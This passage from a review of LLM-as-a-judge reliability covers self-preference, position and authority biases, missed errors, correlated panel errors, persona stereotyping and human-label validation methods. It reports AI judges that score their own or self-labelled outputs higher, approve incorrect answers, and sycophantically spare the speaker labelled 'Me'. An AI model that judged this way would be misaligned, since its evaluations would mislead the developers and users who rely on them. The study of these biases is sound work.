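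Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, though they weren't told who had made each one. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every selection the same scores. Leaving out judges after seeing their scores is a weakness, but average self-preference was also not significant in an analysis that included all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. The effect did differ widely, so some judges may favour their own selections and others may underrate theirs.

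The researchers then told each judge whether a selection was its own or another language model's, but half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, compared with about 4.5 for those labelled as another model's. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The true source made almost no difference to the scores.

This shows that a judge will score an answer higher merely because it believes the answer is its own. It does not refute the familiarity explanation, because every selection came from the same set of sentences and had equally familiar wording. The result also fits the self-recognition explanation, since a judge that recognises its own style in an ordinary answer could respond to that style as it would to a label.

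The simplest remedy is to hide who wrote each answer, which takes almost no effort. The style of the answers remains visible, though, so a developer comparing the judge model with other models should also use a judge from a different company. The labelling result matters most for AI systems that check their own work, because their prompts often make it obvious who wrote the work.

Similar labels can produce authority bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its supposed author's standing. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges most preferred text labelled as an expert's, then a person's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's. In another experiment they cite, the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Removing the labels solves this problem too, unless the text itself mentions the author's credentials.

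A judge might also favour models trained on its own outputs, since they may copy its style. Early results from Zheng and colleagues make this plausible. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats, mostly with ChatGPT. The average score GPT-4 gave the model's answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The researchers concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model the style that GPT-4 prefers.

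People might also have preferred the new style, so this doesn't prove bias. A fair test would train one copy of a model on the judge's answers and another on equally good answers from an unrelated model, then compare the judge's scores for both copies with blind human ratings. Until someone has tested a judge this way, it should not be the only evaluator of models it helped train.

### Failure to notice wrong answers

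GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong solutions to maths problems it could solve itself. Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6, but it often copied the mistake from one of the answers. Giving it a reference solution that it had written separately reduced the failures to 3. The separate solution requires an extra call for each question and helps only if the judge can find the right answer.

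In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a larger test from difficult questions whose answers a program can check. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style is little help in telling which is correct. The benchmark has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

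A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts disagree. A judge that tossed a coin for each order would score 25%, while one that chose consistently but for irrelevant reasons would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 80.9%.

Each model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6%. The gap between judging and solving varied by subject, and on coding problems Claude solved 88.1% but judged only 64.3% of pairs correctly.

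Judges have improved greatly since then. Norman and colleagues ran JudgeBench in spring 2026 with one verdict per pair, which gives the same model a higher score than the original rule does.

| Judge | Released | JudgeBench, one verdict per pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% |
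| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% |

The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the models might do even better in normal use. On MT-bench, where the correct verdict is a human preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than two points higher than GPT-4o. Better reasoning seems to help a judge much more when there is a right answer than when it has to predict what people prefer.

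A judge that scores 96% on JudgeBench may still miss its own mistakes, because the benchmark contains errors that GPT-4o made in 2024. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Testing a current judge properly would require errors from current models, preferably including the judge's own.

Choosing between two answers is also easier than deciding whether a single answer is correct. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that language models recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. If 90% of outputs are correct, such a judge is right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than a program that approves everything. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency to approve incorrect outputs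 agreeableness bias. AICET proposes a minority veto, which rejects an output when enough judges object, even if most approve it. The veto would probably reject more correct outputs too.

Sometimes a judge gives the wrong verdict even though the model contains information that points to the right one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on pairs of answers in which the better-looking one is worse. The models' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time when averaged over both orders of the answers. With a single order, the figure was 48.3%, because position bias partly hid the models' preference for longer answers.

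The researchers then trained a small classifier on each model's internal activations as it judged. The classifier was right 84.6% of the time, partly because it learned that the shorter answer usually won in this dataset. It still scored 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. On JudgeBench, it did no better than the judges' own verdicts. This suggests that the judges could often tell which answer was better when appearances were misleading, but couldn't tell which was correct on difficult problems. The method requires human labels, and it also requires access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

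People make similar mistakes. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd raters working under time pressure may choose the more plausible or the longer answer when they can't check a difficult solution. A judge that spots an error in that answer will disagree with them, as happened with the data-analysis reports. For a maths tutor or a medical summary, a developer should want the correct verdict even if it lowers agreement with raters.

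### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%.$$

If all three judges fail on the same items, the majority verdict is still right only 80% of the time, and the developer has paid for two extra verdicts that don't improve accuracy.

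*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel agreed more with human annotators on whether answers to factual questions were correct, with a kappa of 0.76 against GPT-4's 0.63 on one dataset. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to Chatbot Arena's, and it cost less than a seventh as much. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Arena voters ranked it fourth. Mixing models from different companies reduces this kind of favouritism. But part of the panel's lead came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73.

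Larger panels add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their majority. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth

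$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$ votes. The result was about the same, 2.0, when the judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. People's errors were correlated too, but less strongly. The same calculation for the human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

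On the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same quality. The best single judge scored 71.8% there and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other datasets. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli identified the best judge from the same human labels. A developer without labels would not have known to use Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second.

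Combining the judges' votes in a better way can recover some of the loss. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (August 2026) describes a method that estimates how reliable each judge is and which judges tend to agree with each other. It gives less weight to agreement between judges that usually vote alike. The method needs no human labels and alternates between estimating the correct label for each item and updating its estimates about the judges. On three tasks with ten judges, it was right 79% to 91% of the time, 7 to 10 percentage points better than weighting judges by their estimated reliability alone.

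Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent judges, but those methods treat errors as independent. Methods that model the links between judges can also use patterns that a vote count ignores. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian gives an example of three judges, two of which tend to agree when the correct label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. Disagreement between those two is evidence for label 1, even if the majority voted for 0.

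No such method can detect a bias that all the judges share if it uses only their verdicts. A panel of the four judges that preferred Markdown in Soumik's test would agree most of the time and so look reliable. A model from another company may have the same weakness, so before adding another judge, a developer should check whether it makes different errors on a sample with trusted labels.

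## Errors that arise when the judge stands in for a particular person

A judge that predicts a particular person's choice can make errors that don't arise with general verdicts. It may treat the person as a typical member of a group, ignore the person's profile, give too much weight to a stated preference, or change its verdict because of how the prompt refers to the person. Changing one part of the prompt at a time can reveal each error, just as swapping two answers reveals position bias. Most of the evidence comes from hate-speech labels and invented conversations, so it shows that the errors occur but not how often they would affect choices between chatbot replies.

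### Stereotyping and flattening

A judge stereotypes when it infers a person's taste from their group. If Maria's profile gives her age as 70, a judge might predict that she wants a traditional recipe. A judge flattens a group when its predictions for the members vary less than their actual choices.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, trace both the misportrayal and the flattening to training. Online text rarely records its author's identity, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone who can see. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore reproduce what outsiders write. Training also rewards a model for producing the most probable text, which favours a group's most common opinion over rarer ones.

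To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people for a study of 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered from the perspective of each identity. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. Six measures of similarity, applied to each of the four models, gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model wrote that it could not see the US-Mexico border.

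The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-4's answers remained less varied even when the researchers set its temperature, which controls randomness, so high that some of its output was nonsense. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of group members, but did not remove the problem.

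The misportrayal did not appear when the task was to label messages as toxic or not, because the assigned identity barely changed the answers. Choosing between two recipes is more like labelling messages than describing one's life, so telling a judge the person's demographic group might be more likely to have little effect on its choice than to produce a stereotyped one.

But this depends on the model. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, had three small open models label social media comments as hate speech or not, each time answering as a member of a particular group. They compared the models' labels with those of real annotators in those groups. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the two groups in each pair, so a low number means the groups often disagree.

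| Groups compared | Real annotators | Nemo 12B, answering as a member | Llama 3.1 8B, answering as a member | Llama 3.1 8B, predicting the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| White and Black people | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Christians and atheists | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Liberals and conservatives | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay people | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

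When Llama 3.1 answered as a member of each group, it exaggerated the differences between groups in all five pairs. When it predicted each group's answer instead, it understated them in three. Piot and Parapar suggest that Nemo may be the best calibrated, because its simulated groups disagreed about as much as real ones in every pair except the political one. But a model can reproduce how much two groups disagree without reproducing what either group thinks, and the labels Nemo gave as a group member agreed with the annotators' overall majority no better than chance, with kappas between −0.04 and −0.02.

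Flattening is sometimes the best strategy. Suppose 70% of a group prefers the detailed recipe, and the judge has no other information about its members. Predicting the detailed recipe for everyone would be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if the judge predicted it for a random 70% of them. The uniform prediction is therefore better for a developer who wants to predict individual choices, but a developer who counts the verdicts to estimate demand would wrongly conclude that everybody in the group wants the detailed recipe.

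### When group knowledge helps, and who bears the errors

Stereotypes can make predictions more accurate on average when groups differ. Suppose 70% of one group prefer a detailed recipe to a short one, and 70% of another group of the same size prefer the short one. A judge that predicts each person's choice from their group will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that knows nothing about them.

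| | Guessing at random | Predicting the group's usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| People who share their group's usual taste (70%) | 50% | 100% |
| People who don't (30%) | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone | 50% | 70% |

Average accuracy rises by 20 points, but every error now affects someone whose taste is unusual for their group. If the same people differ from their group on many items, the judge predicts their preferences less accurately with the profile than without one.

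Models can be useful for estimating a group's opinions. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 120 online comments, each labelled as toxic or not by at least 50 members of the relevant group. Models and people then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as averaging the labels of three to five women.

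A single person's label is a poor estimate of a group average because it can only be yes or no. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's label implies either 100% or 0%. The models also did better than people who were asked to estimate the percentage, including people estimating for their own group. This is evidence that models can estimate group averages, but not that they can predict what Maria would say, because even if the 70% estimate is perfect, predicting that each woman will find the comment toxic is wrong for three in ten.

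The estimates were worse for some groups than for others. On a second dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the open model GPT-OSS-120B made larger errors as the group became more specific, and its errors were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were also better than most models at estimating how non-binary people's reactions to a comment would differ from men's.

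Average accuracy can hide such errors. If a group makes up 10% of users and the judge's accuracy for its members falls from 70% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only two points. Reporting accuracy for each group would reveal the drop, but not errors about unusual members of a large group, so a developer should also report accuracy for people who disagree with their own group's majority.

### Returning the judge's own preference or the majority's

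Substitution occurs when a judge gives its own preferred answer, or the majority's, regardless of the person's profile. The judge's preference can differ from the majority's, as it did when judges favoured the more correct data-analysis report and most users chose the other one. A judge can reach a verdict without a profile, so adding a profile that contains nothing relevant may not change the verdict.

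To test whether a judge uses a person's profile, a developer can run the same comparisons with that profile, with someone else's and with none, then check the verdicts against the person's own choices. Pairs on which people disagree work best for this test, because a good judge should give the same verdict for everyone when one answer is plainly bad.

| Result over many people and contested pairs | Likely explanation |
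|---|---|
| Verdicts are the same with the person's own profile, someone else's or none | The judge ignores the profile |
| Verdicts change, but a person's own profile predicts their choices no better than someone else's | The judge reacts to profiles without learning anything useful about the person |
| A person's own profile works better than a random person's, but no better than that of someone in the same demographic group | The judge uses only the person's group |
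| A person's own profile works better than that of someone in the same group | The judge uses information about the individual |

Some earlier results look like substitution. Li and colleagues' model usually chose the same PRISM reply whether the profile was real or invented. In Dong and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4 did about as well with only a person's religion as with the full profile. Profiles change other judges' output without making it more accurate. A 2026 MCML (a machine-learning centre in Munich) paper on hate speech found that demographic profiles made models less confident but did not bring their labels closer to people's. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) found that models used some demographic details in a profile but not others.

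A swap test can reuse existing predictions. He and colleagues could do this for PERSONAJUDGE because several annotators had judged each item and the judge had already predicted each annotator's verdict. An annotator's own examples worked better than other people's for 15 of 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 of 21 on helpfulness, so on helpfulness, at least, the benefit was not limited to a few unusual people.

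Removing information also shortens the prompt, which could change the verdict by itself. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. Its judges read an invented conversation history, a new request and one response, then decided whether the response used the user's information correctly, too little or too much. In 50 scenarios, deleting the parts of the history that stated the relevant preference raised the share of correct responses marked as faulty by 55.2 percentage points. Deleting the same number of unrelated turns changed it by only 2.0 points. The judges were clearly using the relevant information, so substitution is not inevitable when the history contains evidence relevant to the request.

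Asking a judge to reason at length can make it more likely to give its own verdict instead of predicting other people's. Amin and colleagues tested four models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning could make their estimates for non-binary people less accurate. The written reasoning suggests this happened because the models drifted from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity.

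*APM* is a benchmark for personalised systems that makes both substitution and stereotyping useless. Its simulated users have writing traits, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden random rule links these traits to the answers they like. In one run enthusiastic users may prefer persuasive answers, and in another they may dislike them. Let $a_i$ indicate whether a user has trait $i$, $J_j(y)$ be the judge's score for quality $j$ in answer $y$, and $C_{ji}$ be how much trait $i$ makes a user like quality $j$. If a system ignores the user, its expected score is

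$$E\Big[\sum_{i,j} C_{ji}\,a_i\,J_j(y)\Big] = \sum_{i,j} E[C_{ji}]\,E[a_i\,J_j(y)] = 0,$$

because each $C_{ji}$ is as likely to be negative as positive. A judge that overrates long or polite answers can't change this. A system can score above zero only by learning how a user's past messages relate to their preferences. Real tastes are not random, though, so success on this test would not show that a system or a judge can predict what actual people like.

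### Overusing stated preferences

Suppose Maria once told a chatbot that she loves spicy food, and now asks for a recipe for a friend with a sore throat. A judge overuses her preference if it favours the spicier recipe, or if it scores an answer higher just because the answer mentions her love of spice. A simple test for the second error is to add "Since you love spicy food" to one of two identical answers, so that any rise in its score comes from the mention.

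*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise when a preference applies. Each model was given a request and one stored preference, and had to classify the preference as one that should be ignored, should influence the answer or should determine it. For example, a liking for music with a strong rhythm should not affect a request for something to fall asleep to. People recognised 86% of the preferences that should be ignored, while DeepSeek-V3 recognised 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. The smallest of the four models did worst, although Feng and colleagues conclude that stronger models are worse at this.

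Feng and colleagues also had models write answers, which often stuck too closely to a stored preference or added unneeded suggestions based on it. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rate how serious these writing faults were, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two people (weighted kappa of 0.87). But they had told GPT-4.1 the correct use of each preference. Without this information, it had missed most of the preferences that should be ignored. The high agreement therefore shows that GPT-4.1 can check an answer against a known standard, not that it can work out when a preference matters.

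Zhang and colleagues found that some judges reward an answer just for mentioning the user's traits. Such mentions affected GPT-5.4's ratings almost as little as they affected the human annotators'. Across the five models, those that mentioned traits more often in their own answers tended to reward such mentions more as judges. The rated answers also differed in other ways, so a better test would compare answers that differ only in whether they mention a trait.

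Liu and colleagues' results weaken the general claim that judges overlook overuse. The table covers 100 of their scenarios, each with one correct and one faulty response.

| | Recognised that a response used too little information | Recognised that a response used information that did not apply | Marked a correct response as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two people | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
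| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

Three of the four judges recognised overuse of information about as often as people did, though Kimi K2.5 also rejected many correct responses. The judges were much worse than people at noticing when a response left out information it should have used. In the full benchmark, they described 26.6% of these responses as using too much information. A developer who followed such a verdict would make the system use even less of the information it should use.

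The human results also show that overuse is partly a matter of opinion, since the two annotators recognised little more than half of the cases the benchmark counts as overuse. The users were invented, so nobody could ask them which cases they considered overuse.

Comparing two responses is easier for a judge than scoring one. When judges saw the correct and faulty responses side by side, they picked the correct one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each response separately, the correct one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. Choosing the better of two responses is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell whether a single response uses a person's information well.

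### How the prompt refers to the person

A prompt can tell the judge to answer as Maria or ask it what Maria would choose. In the hate-speech study, Llama 3.1 agreed more with the annotators' overall majority when it predicted what members of a group would say than when it answered as one of them. Kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.37 for women and from 0.00 to 0.31 for Christians, and it rose at least slightly for all ten groups. Nemo and Qwen 3 agreed with the majority hardly better than chance under either wording, so the advantage may not carry over to other models.

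Piot and Parapar suggest that a model told to answer as someone may project its own judgement onto that person. This doesn't fit Llama 3.1's results very well. If the model had given its own judgement each time, its Christian and atheist answers should have agreed, but they agreed no more than chance would predict (kappa was zero). The wordings also differed in the identity they gave the model, since the prediction prompts used one from the opposite group. For example, a prompt asking whether women would consider a comment hateful began "You are a man." A fairer test would change only the question and compare the answers with one person's own choices.

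The label on a speaker can also affect the verdict. Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, used arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. They asked four models which editor's behaviour was more problematic, and replaced one editor's username with "Me" without changing what anyone said. The table shows how often the models blamed the attacker.

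| Who was called "Me" | Attack included | Attack removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.7% | 48.2% |
| The attacker | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Someone else | 70.5% | 54.8% |

The attacker may not always have been most at fault, but the label "Me" gave the models no new evidence about who was. The label had almost no effect when they only had to say whether an attack had occurred. The size of the bias varied widely between models. When the attack was included, the attacker's share of the blame fell by about 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only two for GPT-4.1 mini.

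Calling someone other than the attacker "Me" seemed to improve the verdicts, probably only because the models avoided blaming "Me". With two speakers, that left only the attacker to choose. When the attack was included and the models had to name the attacker, the improvement was 13.1 points with two speakers and disappeared with six.

Farzi and colleagues also report that 26.8% of the verdicts that had blamed the attacker changed when the attacker was relabeled "Me", and 40.6% changed with the attack removed. Some of these changes were probably random, because the models' answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. The average shifts in the table are better evidence of bias. The models may also have avoided "Me" partly because it looks unlike the usernames around it. Testing another unusual label, such as "Speaker X", would show how much of the effect comes from the first person.

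The labels in this experiment are third-person, even though the transcript names one speaker "Me". Crowd workers marked the attacks, and the editors never said whom they blamed.

The bias could still affect person-specific predictions if a judge reads a transcript of Maria's complaint about a chatbot in which her messages are labelled "Me". To check, a developer can run the same transcript with "Me", with her name and with a neutral label, then have a person review any case in which the verdict changes.

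## Testing and correcting a judge with a sample of human labels

With a few hundred human labels, a developer can check whether a judge is a reasonable substitute for an outside annotator and can remove the bias from its average verdict. But the judge saves less human work than one might expect, and the developer can't tell from outside annotators' labels whether it predicts what a particular user wants.

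### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed this test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* to help researchers decide between hiring another annotator and using a language model. Suppose three annotators and a judge have all compared the same 100 pairs of recipes. The researchers then take these steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each pair, find the share of the other two who agree with that annotator and the share who agree with the judge.
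2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. Pairs with equal shares count for both.
3. Lower the annotator's figure by an allowance, $\varepsilon$, because the model costs less. The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly above the lowered one. If so, the judge wins against that annotator.
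5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge matches the others better than the left-out annotator on 10 pairs, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 85% of pairs, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 90%. If the annotator is an expert, the judge has to beat 70%, which it clearly does ($t = -3.0$). If the annotator is a crowd worker, it has to beat 80%, and 100 pairs are too few to show that it does ($t = -1.0$). A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the result depends heavily on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models, nearly all of the models failed on nearly every dataset when it was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every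 one when it was above 0.3.

The main experiment covered ten datasets and six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models could not process images, so they were tested on only eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | What the annotators did | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | Chose the better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rated summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
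| LGBTeen | Rated emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rated the quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Framing | Answered yes-or-no questions about climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Described features of skin lesions | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | Classified the link between two words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Labelled opinions in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
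| CEBaB-S | Guessed a review's star rating | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Described abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. With four solved examples in the prompt, two models also passed on SummEval. At least one model passed with at least one prompt on every dataset except MT-bench, the only one made up of choices between chatbot answers.

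The models may have failed without being worse judges than the experts, because a judge also fails when there is too little data to show that it is good enough. Only about two experts had labelled each MT-bench item, so leaving one out usually left only one verdict for comparison. A pass can also mislead, because on heavily skewed ratings, such as SummEval's for factual consistency, a program that always answered 5 would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rarer labels more weight in such cases. They also ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree, since a judge can more easily beat careless annotators.

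### When different people label different items

The original test requires at least 30 items per annotator, which rules out many studies of preference. For example, the 288 participants in Bamberger and colleagues' study each compared only ten pairs of arguments about plastics, too few to test the judge against any one participant.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid this problem by ignoring who gave each label. They draw items at random, take three human labels for each and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. They then replace one of the three labels with the judge's and calculate alpha again. After repeating this hundreds of times, they pass the judge if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

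$$R_{\text{mixed}} > R_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1 - R_{\text{human}}),$$

where $R$ is alpha for the all-human or mixed panel. On MultiPref, human alpha was 0.28, so the mixed panel's alpha could fall by about 0.07.

In simulations with known right answers, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than the annotators when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the worse judges. The researchers also checked the test on a dataset of photographs with known labels. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

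Newer judges still failed often. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt. With each judge's best prompt, the number rose to 95, although trying several prompts gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

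Passing the test means little when the human labelers hardly agree with each other. Their alpha was 0.12 or lower on four datasets of preferences between generated images, videos, voices or web pages. Simulated judges that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Pooling everyone's labels also favours the majority. In a simulation with a large and a small group of annotators, a judge that accurately followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated, while one that ignored the small group usually passed. The researchers therefore suggest running the test separately for each group. On a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed with all annotators together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed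 among Latinx annotators, but a good judge can fail one of 13 tests by chance.

Even 100 labelled items can be hard to collect when few people can label them. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) developed the SparseAlign method for code in old programming languages such as COBOL, where experts are scarce. But no method can remove the uncertainty of a very small sample. If a judge matches an expert on 20 of 25 items, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 59% to 93%.

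### When several answers are acceptable

A judge and an annotator may choose different answers even though each would have accepted the other's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual practice of combining human ratings into one correct label hides this.

Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs of recipes, one recipe is clearly better, and in the other 40, either is acceptable. When annotators have to choose in those 40, they usually pick the shorter recipe.

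| | Matches on 60 clear pairs | Matches on 40 pairs with two acceptable answers | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| Judge Y | 50 | 30 | 80% |

A developer who looked only at the agreement rate would choose judge Y, although it makes ten real mistakes and judge X makes none. The difference would be obvious if the annotators could mark every acceptable answer. In the March 2025 preprint, common validation methods made this kind of error and selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers' own method selected.

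Predicting Maria's choice requires a different label. Both recipes may be acceptable in general, but if she reliably picks the short one, the judge should predict that choice. Asking her only which recipes are acceptable would not record which one she prefers.

### Why these tests don't carry over to first-person labels

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge in the alternative annotator test always gives the majority's answer. On every item, this judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the person left out does. Rewarding this makes sense for general verdicts, but the test gives a judge no credit for knowing how one person differs from the others.

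Suppose Maria chooses the short recipe for her dinner, but three annotators who have read her profile all guess that she would choose the detailed one. Whichever annotator the researchers leave out, the other two agree with that annotator, so a judge that correctly predicts the short recipe loses every comparison. Adding Maria as a fourth annotator would not solve the problem, because her answer would count as one vote among several, even though only she can say which recipe she prefers.

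Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for cases with a single trusted expert, which compares how well the judge and less expert people match the expert's labels. A developer could adapt it by treating Maria as the expert on her own taste and comparing the judge with people who have read the same information about her. The comparison would be fair, but these people would be easy to outperform, since Dong and colleagues' crowd workers were often wrong when they had only a profile. The developer should also compare the judge with a majority predictor and with how consistently Maria repeats her own choices, and would need many users to draw conclusions about a product.

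### Correcting a judge's average

A developer may be able to estimate how often people prefer model A to model B even with a judge that can't replace a human annotator. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an average by combining many predictions with a smaller number of human labels.

Suppose a judge prefers model A in 58% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate random sample of 400 pairs, the judge prefers A in 60% and people prefer it in 54%. The judge therefore overrates A by about six points, and the corrected estimate is

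$$58\% + (54\% - 60\%) = 52\%.$$

Without the correction, the large number of verdicts would give false confidence in the 58% estimate, which has a standard error of only half a point but is probably about six points too high.

The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and people disagree on individual pairs. If they disagree on 20% of the labelled pairs, the judge wrongly favours A on 13% and wrongly favours B on 7%, which produces the six-point difference. The variance of this difference is $0.20 - 0.06^2 = 0.1964$, so the standard error is

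$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1964}{400} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{10{,}000}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}.$$

The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 54% with a standard error of 2.5 points. The ten thousand extra verdicts therefore improve the precision about as much as 80 more human labels would.

Giving the judge less weight improves the result. The general formula is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{Y}_{400} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{10{,}000} - \bar{J}_{400}),$$

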